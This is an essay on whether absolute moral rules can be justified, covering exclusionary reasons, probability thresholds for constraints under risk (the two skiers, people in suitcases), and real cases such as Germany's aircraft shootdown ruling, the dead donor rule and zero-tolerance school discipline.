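The legal philosopher Joseph Raz tried to explain how an order or a promise can settle what to do. We weigh ordinary reasons against each other. If a friend asks for a lift to the airport, we consider the request along with the traffic and our other plans. Raz thought that orders, promises and laws also provide "exclusionary reasons", which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons.

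Michael Moore's *Requiem for a Concept* (2023) discusses Raz's example of Jeremy, a soldier whose commander orders him to take a civilian's van. Jeremy is convinced the arguments against taking it are stronger. But he believes his position in the army requires him to obey lawful orders regardless of their merits, so he doesn't think it is up to him to act on those arguments.

It can be rational to follow a rule that gives the wrong answer if the person who made the rule is better placed to judge. For example, two people who disagree about a debt may ask an arbitrator to settle it. If one of them treats the decision as a reason and then adds arguments the arbitrator has already considered, he counts those arguments twice.

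Moore finds three possible meanings of excluding a reason. Raz meant that the reason shouldn't motivate the person. Moore objects that Jeremy's commander wants the van and doesn't normally care about Jeremy's motives. Excluding a reason could instead mean that it no longer counts towards what is right. Moore thinks people commonly see promises and moral bans this way. He thinks they are mistaken, because good reasons don't stop being good when somebody gives an order. In the patrol's case, the ten soldiers' lives matter whether or not the army has a rule.

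Moore prefers to say that a strong moral ban usually outweighs such reasons. He uses an image Raz suggested to him, of water rising behind a dam. Nobody in front of the dam sees the water until it spills over the top, but every drop raises the water level.

Finally, excluding a reason could mean not thinking about it. Moore accepts that people often have good reason to stop deliberating once they have made a decision or taken expert advice. But he thinks a ban on thinking about the consequences of keeping a moral rule suits only children and other beginners. That seems too quick, because an experienced adult in an emergency may judge no better than a beginner, and the argument from error applies to both.

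Almeida Ribeiro (2018), in *Between Legality and Anarchy*, notes that Raz allowed people to disregard a rule if the authority had made a clear mistake. A clear mistake need not be a large one. If someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which is not a whole number, and gets a whole number, the total is obviously wrong, though perhaps only slightly. A total that is wrong by thousands may look fine until someone redoes the sum.

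Almeida Ribeiro thinks the gap is manageable because only a tolerable share of cases are doubtful. He mentions *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned, though the law on wills contained no such exception. Unlike the judges, who could see that something had gone wrong without making difficult predictions, the patrol leader can't tell whether the rule is mistaken without doing the calculation he is likely to get wrong.

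### When other people have stopped keeping the rule

Some rules are worth keeping only if others keep them. Smart pointed out that in a country of anarchists who always did the opposite of what they were told, a driver should drive on the right if the rule was "keep left". In his view, the rule of the road simply helps drivers predict what others will do.

What others do can also make a rule too lenient. Hooker imagines ten people falling off a ship while ten others stand on deck, each able to throw a lifejacket. In a world where everyone followed a good code, one throw each would be enough. But if the other nine do nothing, someone who throws one lifejacket and stops has let nine people drown. (Hooker's code avoids this with a further rule about preventing disasters.)

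The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *What Deontological Bars?* looks for a general principle about when such rules must be followed. It starts with the rule against assassinating elected leaders. Somebody always thinks a leader's policies will kill thousands, and far more people believe they can predict the results of an assassination than really can. If they all acted on their predictions, no leader would be safe. This suggests testing an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. But by that test Ukraine should abolish its army, since there would be no wars if every country did so.

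The essay then considers a rule against being the first to break a norm that generally works. Under this rule, Ukraine may keep its army because other countries already have armies. But the rule would also let the blog exaggerate the merits of a good charity, since plenty of bloggers already spread misinformation. The essay therefore settles on a narrower exception. People shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so badly that cooperating would let their enemies take advantage of them.

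The essay acknowledges that this is hard to apply. A blogger who loses 10% of his subscribers to less honest rivals is suffering for his honesty, but probably not enough to justify lying, and the essay can't specify what percentage would be enough. People who want to break a norm will also look for signs that it has already collapsed. The essay mentions the attempts to assassinate President Trump, but doesn't treat them as justifying retaliation.

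A harder case is whether people who fear AI may support the least irresponsible of the companies building it. The essay compares this to taking a job as a concentration camp guard, expecting to be only 90% as brutal as the other guards. The prisoners would be slightly better off, and the rule against working there has plainly broken down. The essay acknowledges that its reasoning about the AI companies would also justify taking the job, and it offers no way to rule this out without also requiring Ukraine to disarm.

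The question is hard partly because people keep rules for different reasons, and a breach by others weakens some of those reasons more than others. Suppose an army forbids killing prisoners, and the enemy starts killing the prisoners it holds. The army can no longer hope that sparing prisoners will protect its own men, so the rule has lost its point if that was its only purpose. If the rule exists because patrol leaders are poor judges of when a killing is necessary, it is still needed, since the enemy's cruelty doesn't improve their judgment and anger may well make it worse. If the rule exists because nobody may kill a harmless man, it still protects the prisoner, who may have had nothing to do with what his own side did.

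## Can an absolute ban cope with risk?

People often can't tell whether an act would break a rule. Suppose the patrol leader sees a man on a ridge pointing what looks like a rifle at his soldiers. If the man is a sniper, shooting him wouldn't kill an innocent person, but if he is a shepherd with a stick, it would. The rule "never intentionally kill an innocent person" doesn't settle whether to shoot when the man is probably a sniper.

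Someone who thinks the ban can be outweighed can simply weigh a killing by its probability. If wrongly killing an innocent person is as bad as losing 100 lives, a 4% chance of doing so is as bad as losing four, and the patrol leader may shoot to save ten soldiers. But an absolutist gives the killing infinite weight, so even a 4% chance of it has infinite weight. Absolutists therefore need another account of what the ban forbids when an act only might break it.

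### How much risk is too much?

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers. One is to forbid any act that has any chance of breaking the rule, which would forbid nearly everything. If breaking a promise is absolutely wrong, for example, anything you do today might be wrong, because you may have made a promise years ago and forgotten it. Judges could never send anyone to prison either, because evidence never makes guilt completely certain.

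Another answer is to forbid only acts that are certain to break the rule. The rule would then almost never apply. A general who was 99.9% sure that a village contained only civilians could bomb it if the benefits were large enough.

The remaining option is a limit on probability, such as 5%. Below the limit, good enough results can justify the risk, and above it nothing can. (Threshold deontology sets a different kind of limit, on how much harm is at stake.) The problem with a probability limit is that small risks add up. If courts convict only when they are 99% sure of guilt, about 100 of every 10,000 people convicted will be innocent. Anscombe held that nobody may ever knowingly punish an innocent person. Huemer argues that it would then seem wrong to set up any system of criminal punishment, since we know it will punish some innocent people.

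Anscombe's defenders could appeal to the doctrine of double effect, since officials foresee these mistakes but don't intend them. But a judge who sends a man to prison does intend to punish that man, who may be innocent.

It also doesn't help to say that the judge doesn't intend to punish the defendant *as* an innocent person. Huemer points out that a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering could say the same, since his plan would have worked as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. To condemn the pilot, defenders of the doctrine have to say that he meant to kill the inhabitants and had good reason to think they were innocent. They then have to say how good that reason must be, which brings back the question of probability.

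### The two skiers

The best-known objection to a limit on probability comes from Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their case, as Tarsney restates it in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, two skiers are coming down a mountain by different routes, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. He may kill a skier who is trying to kill people, but must never kill one who is unaware of the danger. He can't tell whether either skier knows of the danger or intends to kill.

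Suppose the limit is 5%, and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Each shot is within the limit. But the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is

1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.0784, or 7.84%.

The marksman may therefore shoot the first skier, and he may shoot the second, but he may not shoot both.

Two acts can each be fine alone but not together, even in ordinary cases. In Huemer's example, a bomb-disposal officer can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but it will explode if she cuts both. Cutting the second wire is dangerous only because she has cut the first. Huemer's principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong" is meant for cases like the marksman's, where the acts don't affect each other in this way. Each of his shots saves ten people at a 4% risk whether or not he fires the other.

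The skiers are an imperfect example because absolutists disagree about who counts as innocent. Anscombe used "innocent" to mean "not harming", and a skier about to bury ten people is harming them even if he doesn't know it. Huemer prefers the example of criminal trials for this reason, but the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

An absolutist could treat the 5% as a limit on the total risk from all of a person's actions. After the first shot the marksman has only about 1% left, so he must let the second group die. This makes his duty to the second group depend on which group he saved first. Huemer notes that such a limit would also give jurors different standards of proof. A juror who had once convicted somebody with a 4% chance of being innocent might have to be 99% sure next time, while a new juror would need to be only 95% sure. If all juries shared one limit, they would reach it after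 about 1,000 convictions, even if each person convicted had only a 1 in 20,000 chance of being innocent.

### Should the risks be added together?

In 2008, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith that a constraint may rest on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to a 4% risk of being wrongly killed, but neither faces the combined risk of 7.84%, so on this view the marksman may shoot both. The same reasoning would permit criminal courts, which are almost certain to punish some innocent people but can keep the risk to each person low.

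This deals with the skiers, but it doesn't help when all the risks fall on the same person. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) describes a doctor treating a patient for three conditions. Each drug has an acceptably small chance of harming her, but the combined risk is over the limit. If the doctor gives her just two drugs with a 4% risk each, she alone faces the same 7.84% total risk.

Pruss (2022) imagines someone pushing a well-armoured bystander in front of a trolley to save five people. If the bystander has only a 1% chance of dying, this seems acceptable. But suppose this keeps happening to the same bystander, with five new people in danger each time. He will eventually die, after the pushes have saved about 500 people on average. A 5% limit on the risk of death would allow a plan to push him five times (a 4.9% risk) but not six (5.9%). Yet if he survives the first five pushes,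 the sixth is no more dangerous than the first. Somebody who judged each push separately would never reach the limit and would almost certainly kill him in the end.

In Huemer's more damaging example, a soldier in a just war can use any of three tactics to end the war, and each would save many times more people than it killed. The table shows what happens if nobody may impose more than a 10% risk of wrongful death on any one person.

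| Tactic | Chance of killing innocent people | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Is it within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 10.1% | No |
| Bomb a building with 500 people inside, who are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| Let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians | 100% | 10% | Yes |

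The soldier would have to choose the certain death of a million civilians over a 10.1% chance of killing one. Aboodi and his colleagues could add a rule against acts that are sure to kill some innocent person. But that rule would require adding up the risks to different people, which their reply was supposed to avoid. They are right that the two skiers have separate complaints, but that doesn't show that the number of people with a complaint is irrelevant.

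### Decision theories for absolutists

Other philosophers have tried to replace the fixed limit. Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that any theory with a fixed limit on risk will judge some acts differently depending on whether we describe them one at a time or together. Fixed limits also give poor guidance when every option exceeds them. If the marksman had to choose between a 6% and a 60% risk of killing an innocent person, a 5% limit would forbid both and give him no reason to prefer the 6%.

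Lee-Stronach therefore suggests that absolutists compare their options. They could choose the act with the least expected wrongdoing, and consider the good it does only to break ties. This avoids paralysis, because people may always take the least risky option. But it is so strict that if not shooting carried even slightly less risk of a wrongful killing, the marksman could never shoot, however many people the avalanche threatened. Courts would have to acquit everyone, unless failing to punish the guilty was a wrong of the same rank as punishing the innocent.

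The alternative is to put a ceiling on how much good results can count against a wrong. As a toy example, suppose a wrongful killing counts as −100 and saving *n* people counts as

90*n*/(*n* + 10).

Saving ten people is then worth 45, saving a thousand is worth about 89, and saving any number is worth less than 90. Nothing can justify killing somebody who is certainly innocent. But a 4% risk of killing an innocent person counts as only −4, so the marksman may shoot to save ten.

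The drawback is that large numbers of lives hardly matter. In this example, saving a million people scores less than one point higher than saving a thousand. Lee-Stronach responds that the value of doing good can depend on whether one does wrong. If a society tortures a child to make everybody else happy, their happiness may do little to justify it. That is plausible for torture, but it is less clear why the millionth person the marksman saves should count for so much less than the first, particularly when he probably isn't wronging anyone.

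The ceiling doesn't stop risks from adding up either. With the numbers above, a marksman could justify planning to fire 21 such shots but not 22, even though each shot would be justified on its own. In a joint article mentioned in Lee-Stronach's thesis, Lee-Stronach and Seth Lazar argue that absolutists can use ordinary expected values if they have a principled way to decide whether to judge single acts or whole sequences.

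In other work, Lazar gives constraints large but finite weights, as in the sum at the start of this section. This solves the problem of the two skiers. If a wrongful killing counts as 100 lives, the two shots together carry a risk equivalent to eight lives and save twenty, so they are justified together as well as separately. Tarsney objects that this gives up most of what is distinctive about deontology. That seems exaggerated, since a constraint with a weight of 100 lives still forbids the surgeon to kill one patient to save five. But finite weights do give up absolutism, because saving enough people could justify killing someone known to be innocent.

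Tarsney's own proposal is to keep the infinite weight and try to derive the limit from a principle of rational choice. The principle applies, for example, to a choice between two tickets for a fair coin toss, one that pays $1 on heads and one that pays $2 on tails. The tails ticket is clearly better, even though it pays nothing on heads, because it gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2. It "stochastically dominates" the heads ticket, which means that it has at least as good a chance of reaching each level of success and a better chance of reaching at least one.

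Now suppose you have tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon. You can't remember, and you have no way to ask her. Tarsney ranks the possible results, from best to worst, like this:

1. You made the promise and keep it.
2. You made no promise and enjoy the game.
3. You made no promise and paint the house anyway.
4. You made the promise and break it.

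If there is a 50% chance that you promised, painting gives you a 50% chance of the best result and no chance of the worst, while going to the game gives you no chance of the best and a 50% chance of the worst. Both give you a 50% chance of at least the second-best result, so painting dominates. If the chance that you promised is only 49%, painting no longer dominates, because it gives you a 49% chance of at least the second-best result and the game gives you 51%. The 50% limit therefore follows from comparing these chances, so nobody has to choose it.

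A limit of 50% is far too lax for killing or punishment, since it would let a judge sentence a man with a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney accepts that this is a problem but presents the limit as a minimum that absolutists could make stricter. They would then need another argument for the stricter limit. The principle also sets the same limit for murder as for white lies.

Tarsney handles the two skiers by judging each choice separately, so any combination of permissible choices is permissible. This has an odd result if the marksman can hit both skiers with a single bullet. With a 5% limit, he may fire that bullet if he could also have shot them one at a time, because the shot then counts as two choices. If he can only shoot both or neither, he faces one choice with a 7.84% risk, and he must let all twenty people die.

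Tarsney admits that this is a cost but thinks absolutists have to accept something like it. Suppose a person may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand people may presumably each do so, although together they are almost certain to kill somebody. It would be strange if one person could not do the same thing a thousand times, or all at once by pressing a single button. But if she may press that button, it should make no difference if she learns that it will kill exactly ten innocent people, or learns their names. She may then knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, so absolutism is false. Tarsney thinks the least implausible way to block the argument is to distinguish a thousand choices that she carries out with one button from a single choice with the same effects.

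### People in suitcases

The marksman can't tell whether the skiers he might kill are innocent. Kowalczyk (2023), in *People in Suitcases*, considers a case where an innocent person will certainly die but nobody knows which one. Aye, Bea and Cee are each hidden in a suitcase, two on a track in front of a runaway trolley and one on a footbridge above. You can topple the suitcase on the footbridge, which will stop the trolley but kill the person inside. Each of the three has a two-thirds chance of dying if you do nothing and a one-third chance if you topple the suitcase.

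If all three cared only about their own survival, they would want you to push. If a constraint protects each person's interests, as Aboodi and his colleagues suggest, it is hard to see whom it protects here. But pushing still means deliberately killing an innocent person to save two others. In an earlier version of the paper, included in the doctoral thesis *Persons, Populations, and Value* (2020), Kowalczyk argues that both answers lead to problems.

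Suppose someone would push when nobody knows who is where, but not once everybody knows. At noon he starts pushing a rusty lever that takes over an hour to work. At one o'clock the three people look out of their suitcases, and he sees that Aye is on the footbridge. Pushing is no longer in her interest, so he stops. Bea and Cee die, and Aye is mildly traumatised by what nearly happened to her, so it would have been better if he had never touched the lever.

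He could avoid this by predicting that he will stop and therefore not starting. But suppose the lever works instantly, and he can push it either at noon or at one o'clock. If he pushes it at noon, the two survivors will suffer a mild trauma that they would avoid if he waited. He knows that he won't push it once he can see who is on the footbridge, so he pushes it at noon to avoid finding out.

His other option is to plan at noon to push at one o'clock, and then do it even though he can see Aye. Judith Jarvis Thomson once defended a view like this. On this view, Aye's protection depends on whether there was an earlier time when nobody knew where she would be. If someone had foreseen the whole situation thirty years ago, it would matter whether they had also foreseen which suitcase was hers.

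Refusing to push avoids these problems, but Kowalczyk adapts an argument by Caspar Hare to show that refusing has problems of its own. Suppose a second track has its own trolley and three suitcases full of sand, arranged in the same way. You can move any of the three people to the matching position on the second track. If you move anyone, the suitcase on the second footbridge will fall and stop the second trolley. Moving Aye cuts her chance of death from two-thirds to one-third and affects nobody else, so you should apparently move her. The same goes for Bea and then for Cee. But moving all three does the same thing as pushing in the original case.

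An absolutist might stop after moving Aye. If only Aye is moved, her fall can save only sand. If Bea is moved too, there is a two-thirds chance that one of them will die to save the other. Kowalczyk replies that both women would gladly take that chance, and that stopping after Aye puts the causal structure of the situation ahead of the people in it.

*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, an essay on the paper, describes a further version in which a timer controls who moves.

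| When you stop the timer | Who moves to the second track | Aye's chance of death | Bea's | Cee's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Nobody, and the survivor is mildly traumatised | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 12:30 | All three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 13:00 | Aye and Bea | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 13:30 | Aye | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Never | Nobody | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Stopping at 13:30 is better for Aye than never stopping, and no worse for anyone else. Stopping at 13:00 is better still for Bea, and stopping at 12:30 is better still for Cee. But stopping at 12:30 amounts to pushing, so someone who refuses to push must prefer to stop at 12:00. Stopping at 12:00 is worse than never stopping, because it traumatises the survivor for nothing. Each option is therefore worse than some other option.

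A reader of the essay's LessWrong version objected that pushing doesn't make everyone safer, because whoever is on the footbridge will certainly die. That person will die, but Aye doesn't know whether she is that person, and on the evidence anyone has, pushing doubles her chance of survival.

The philosopher Kieran Setiya defends a right to be free of unwanted intervention, which he thinks makes it permissible not to push. Kowalczyk answers that rescuing a drowning man doesn't violate his autonomy unless he wanted to drown, and nobody in the suitcases wants to die. Setiya's point would be stronger if one of the three had objected in advance to being killed for the others, even if the push improved everyone's odds of survival.

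Believers in an absolute ban can reject the argument at the point where Bea moves, by saying that nobody may kill one person to save another, even if both would have accepted the gamble. This is consistent, and natural lawyers who hold that nobody may choose to destroy a human life have a reason to say it. But believers in the ban can't also say that they refuse for the sake of Aye, Bea and Cee, who would all be begging them to push.

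## What has rigidity cost in practice?

Courts, hospitals and schools apply strict rules in cases where a flexible one might do better. *Problems with Rules* (1995), by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how strict rules can fail. The people who write a rule can't foresee every case, so it will sometimes produce a result they would have rejected. The world may also change until the rule no longer serves its purpose. Precise wording makes a rule easier to evade, because people can see how to do something just as harmful without breaking it. And officials who can't openly make an exception may make one secretly, as medieval English jurors did when they invented attacks that would justify a killing.

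### A hijacked plane with passengers aboard

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small plane in Germany and circled over Frankfurt's banking district. He threatened to fly into the headquarters of the European Central Bank unless he could make a telephone call to the United States. The authorities evacuated the city centre. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed after he got his call.

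With this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, the German parliament passed a law that took effect in January 2005. It allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone apparently meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop the attack. Six people who often flew challenged the law, including Burkhard Hirsch, a former vice-president of the parliament.

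The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared the provision void. The judges held that the federal government had no power to use military weapons inside Germany for this purpose, which parliament could have changed by amending the constitution. But they also held that killing the passengers would violate human dignity, a principle that no amendment may affect.

The German constitution allows laws that limit the right to life, but not laws that limit dignity. The judges took dignity to mean that the state may not treat a person as a mere object. Passengers on a hijacked plane can't escape or influence what happens to them, and the hijackers are already treating them as objects. The judges argued that the state would also treat them as objects if the air force shot them down, because it would be killing them as a means of saving others. Shooting down a plane carrying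 only hijackers would instead hold them responsible for their own decision, since they chose the attack and can end it by turning away.

The judges also rejected the claim that anyone who boards a plane consents to being shot down if it becomes a weapon, calling it "an entirely preposterous fiction". Others argued that the passengers were doomed anyway. The judges answered that people have the same dignity however long they have left to live, and that usually nobody could be sure the passengers were doomed. They left open whether citizens might have to give up their lives to save the state itself from destruction, because the law didn't deal with attacks of that kind.

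The main criticism of the ruling is that it may require the state to let many more people die. Lepsius, in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, describes two forms of this argument. One is that the state is in an emergency and should choose the lesser evil. The other, which the interior minister Otto Schily made, is that the state has a constitutional duty to protect the people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted this duty but held that the state may fulfil it only by constitutional means. Lepsius largely approves of the result, though he writes that the judges in a way denied parliament "the right to make tragic choices". He also criticises the way earlier judgments had combined dignity with the right to life, because judges could apply dignity to almost anything and, once they did, could no longer weigh competing interests.

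The air force also probably would not be killing the passengers as a means, because its plan would work just as well if every seat were empty. The same is true of the people in Anscombe's cave who move the rock. Shooting down the plane might therefore be permissible under the doctrine of double effect, so the ruling appears stricter than the rule "never intentionally kill an innocent person". A defender of the ruling could reply, as Nagel does about the bombed village, that the pilot plainly kills the passengers, whatever he says he intends.

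The judges relied partly on evidence that a minister would know little. The pilots' association Vereinigung Cockpit told them that a fighter can approach a suspicious plane only to a limited extent, and that others could generally only guess at the hijackers' aims until the end. Lepsius adds that planes often lose radio contact for harmless reasons. He estimates that the air force would need about half an hour to reach a plane, although a plane can cross all of Germany in an hour.

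This evidence is a good reason for caution, but it wouldn't justify a complete ban by itself. Suppose a plane carries 100 people and would kill 1,000 on the ground. If the hijacker really means to crash it, shooting it down saves the 1,000 and costs the passengers only a few minutes of life. If he doesn't, it kills 100 people for nothing. When the probability that he means it is *p*, shooting saves more lives than it costs if

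1,000*p* > 100(1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. A minister who only counted lives would therefore shoot even if he expected to be wrong nine times out of ten. The ban needs the argument from dignity.

So far the ruling has probably caused no deaths, because Germany hasn't faced such an attack since. But it may have left ministers and pilots to decide unofficially how to respond to one. In 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said that in an emergency he would give the order anyway, and an association of fighter pilots advised its members to refuse. The judges had left open how the criminal law would treat someone who gave such an order or carried it out.

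### Organ donors must be dead

The dead donor rule has had more measurable effects. It forbids surgeons to cause a donor's death by taking organs, so they may remove vital organs only after the donor has died. Living people can still donate one kidney. The rule protects dying patients from doctors who might be more interested in their organs than in their care.

*The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* (2010) credits the rule to Robertson, an American legal scholar who wrote about it in the 1990s, but doctors were already working around the same idea in 1968. That year, a Harvard Medical School committee proposed counting people in an irreversible coma as dead. One of its stated reasons was that older definitions of death caused controversy over obtaining organs.

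The doctor Robert Truog and the bioethicist Franklin Miller think this solution was a fiction. On a ventilator, a patient whose brain has stopped working can still digest food, heal wounds and even carry a pregnancy. In *Should the ethics of vital organ donations be reconsidered?*, Miller says that such donors are not "strictly speaking" dead. He and Truog want surgeons to keep using these donors' organs. They conclude that transplantation already breaks the rule and that dropping the rule would be more honest.

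Truog and Miller also argue that the dead-donor rule protects nobody who needs protection. Doctors already switch off a patient's ventilator when the patient or family asks them to, knowing that the patient will die. If the patient also wanted to donate, taking the organs before switching off the ventilator would lead to the same death and might save several people. In *The Dead-Donor Rule and the Future of Organ Donation* (2013), Truog, Miller and Scott Halpern ask why patients near death on life support shouldn't be allowed to donate this way. They would require valid consent before doctors withdraw treatment.

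Someone who thinks that killing is worse than letting die will reject the comparison with turning off a ventilator. On that view, the disease kills the patient when the ventilator is turned off, but a surgeon who removes a beating heart kills the patient. This defence of the rule doesn't depend on how many organs are lost because of it.

Most defenders in medicine appeal to trust instead. *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* asks readers to imagine a doctor telling a family that their relative is not dead, and that removing his organs now would kill him but improve the chances of a successful transplant. The family might well wonder whether the doctor was acting in the patient's interest. *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* (2018) adds that doctors can't predict accurately enough which patients will inevitably die.

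Nobody knows how many organs are lost because of the dead donor rule. According to NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026), more than 109,000 Americans are waiting for a transplant, and about 12 die every day because of the shortage. Most of the shortage exists because few people die in circumstances that allow donation and some families refuse. The rule contributes because some willing donors take so long to die after doctors withdraw treatment that their organs become unusable. Harvard Medicine (2016) reports the complaint that these donors' families suffer a double loss, because the patient dies without saving anyone.

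The evidence on trust is mixed. In a study published in 2015, Michael Nair-Collins, Sydney Green and Angelina Sutin asked 1,096 Americans about a patient in an irreversible coma who would die from having organs removed. 71% thought donation should be legal in this situation, and 67% said they would want to donate. This suggests that much of the public doesn't share the profession's attachment to the rule.

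However, people may react differently to news about real hospitals. In July 2025, US federal investigators reported that staff arranging donations in the Kentucky area had continued the process with some patients who showed signs of awareness. The Associated Press reported that in the week after the news coverage, an average of 170 people a day removed themselves from the national donor registry, ten times as many as in the same week of 2024. The reaction shows how quickly donors can leave when they suspect that doctors will take organs too early. Because these patients hadn't agreed to have their organs taken before death, it doesn't show that people would object to an open exception for those who had.

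Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 40 experts from 18 countries in *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*. The experts agreed that surgeons should never start removing organs before death, even if the patient wishes it and will inevitably die, and that public trust in this rule is essential. Most of them work in intensive care or donation, so they know the system well, but their agreement doesn't measure what the public would do.

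### Restarting the blood

A newer technique, normothermic regional perfusion, has made it less clear what the rule forbids. Doctors withdraw life support, wait a few minutes after the patient's heart stops, and declare death. Surgeons then connect a pump that sends warm, oxygenated blood through the organs while they are still in the body. When the pump also supplies the chest, the heart starts beating again. Surgeons block the vessels to the head so that the brain doesn't recover.

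The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross told NPR that this breaks the rule. She argued that the only reason doctors may declare death when circulation stops is that nobody is going to restart it, and here the surgeons do. In her view, they are "taking organs from people who are no longer dead".

Procaccio and colleagues' experts avoided this conclusion by defining death as the permanent absence of brain function. On this definition, loss of circulation matters because it cuts off the brain's blood supply, so restoring circulation elsewhere in the body doesn't bring the donor back to life. Turan (2025) goes further in *Thoracoabdominal normothermic regional perfusion*, arguing that hospitals that can afford the technique and have the equipment are morally required to use it.

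But the experts use "permanent" to mean that a function won't return by itself and that nobody will restore it. Some function might return if the pump also sent blood to the brain, so the donor stays dead partly because the surgeons use clamps to prevent that. A critic can call this the kind of evasion Sunstein described, in which people keep the wording of a rule by adjusting what "dead" means. A defender can answer that the old definition is out of date, because nobody had such pumps in mind when writing it. Both descriptions fit, and the rule's wording gives no basis for choosing between them.

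The clamps can also fail. OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025), a safety notice from the American transplant network, confirmed "extremely rare" cases in which blood had reached the brain, for example through a vessel the surgeons hadn't noticed. Two months earlier, HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, had told it in a letter (2025) to set up a group on safety standards. The network's president later wrote, in HRSA's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, that surgeons should cut and drain the vessels as well as block them, and must not use paralysing drugs that could hide signs of life. If a donor showed such signs, the team should return the donor to the doctors who had been treating them.

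The network approved its first national policy on the technique on 6 November 2026, to take effect on 6 December. NPR reports that the policy requires surgeons to cut the vessels too. Claire Morgan, the transplant surgeon who first reported such cases to the agency, said that most surgeons already do this and that donors would gain little protection. The bioethicist Matthew DeCamp objected that the network had set standards for the technique before settling whether it was ethical.

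*Heart Transplantation and Donation After Circulatory Death in Children* (2025) reports that Spain and the United States use both versions, while Britain stopped using the chest version in 2020 because of ethical concerns and now uses only the abdominal one. British surgeons can still transplant these hearts by restarting them in a machine outside the body, so Britain loses fewer hearts than it would under a complete ban. But early results from small numbers of patients suggest that recipients may live longer when surgeons restart the heart inside the donor.

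### A camping fork at school

In 2009 a six-year-old in Delaware, Zachary Christie, took a camping utensil to school to eat lunch with. It combined a fork, a spoon and a small knife, and the school district banned knives regardless of the pupil's intentions. He faced 45 days in a special school for children with behaviour problems. The school board's president defended the rule, saying that no parent wanted a call that their child had lost an eye because somebody pulled out a knife in a scuffle. After the case became national news, the board reduced the penalty for the youngest pupils.

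Delaware had already tried to prevent this sort of result. A school had expelled a girl whose grandmother had sent in a birthday cake and a knife to cut it. The teacher used the knife to serve the cake, then reported the girl. Legislators responded by allowing school boards to modify expulsions case by case, but the law didn't cover suspensions, so it didn't help Zachary.

These policies spread after Congress passed the Gun-Free Schools Act in 1994, which required states that wanted federal education money to expel pupils for at least a year if they brought a gun to school. The act let local officials make exceptions, but many districts adopted fixed penalties for knives, drugs and fighting that left officials less discretion. The aim was to keep weapons out and treat every pupil alike.

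*Are Zero Tolerance Policies Effective in the Schools?* (2008), a review by an American Psychological Association task force, found little support for either aim. Suspension rates varied widely between schools, and depended on the staff and the school as well as on pupils' behaviour. Schools that suspended more pupils tended to have a worse atmosphere and lower test results, even after researchers allowed for pupils' backgrounds. Suspended pupils tended to misbehave more afterwards, and schools continued to punish black pupils disproportionately.

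Much of this evidence was correlational. A school might suspend many pupils because its atmosphere is already bad, and the pupils it suspends might have gone on misbehaving anyway. Later researchers made better comparisons. F. Chris Curran (2016) compared American states before and after they passed zero-tolerance laws. The laws were associated with a rise of half a percentage point in suspension rates, with a larger rise for black pupils than for white pupils. Head teachers didn't consistently report fewer problems after the laws passed.

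A change in school boundaries in Charlotte, North Carolina, sent similar children from the same neighbourhoods to different schools. Andrew Bacher-Hicks, Stephen Billings and David Deming found that those who went to a school with a suspension rate one standard deviation higher were 15 to 20% more likely to be arrested and jailed as adults.

Studies of what happens when schools relax their suspension rules have produced less consistent results. Ashley Craig and David Martin found that after New York stopped suspending middle-school pupils for non-violent disorder, maths scores rose by 0.05 standard deviations more in the schools that the change affected most. Most of the gain went to pupils who wouldn't have been suspended under the old rules. But Nolan Pope and George Zuo found that test scores fell and absences rose when Los Angeles sharply reduced its suspensions. Removing a disruptive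 pupil may sometimes help the rest of the class.

The studies from Charlotte, New York and Los Angeles are about how often schools suspend pupils, not how rigid their rules are. A head teacher with complete discretion could still suspend many pupils. Discretion also has risks. Russell Skiba, a member of the task force, had found with colleagues in 2002 that teachers tended to report white pupils for offences such as smoking and vandalism, and black pupils for ones such as disrespect and making too much noise. Deciding what counts as disrespect takes more judgment than deciding whether a pupil smoked. Clear rules might therefore make discipline fairer, as long as schools didn't punish every breach severely. The case against zero tolerance is stronger as an argument against its penalties than as an argument for leaving everything to the teacher.

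### Counting what did not happen

Zachary Christie's name appeared in newspapers across the country. If the same rule persuaded another boy to leave a knife at home, and he then got into a fight that ended with only a bruise, nobody wrote about it. Even the boy he fought wouldn't know the rule had protected him. People who judge a rule by the stories they hear will therefore tend to underestimate its benefits.

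The unseen benefits may still be small. A defender of any bad rule could claim that it prevents disasters, so it's useful that Curran looked for the benefits of zero tolerance and didn't find them. Comparing places with and without a rule captures its effects on everyone, including people who don't know it affected them.

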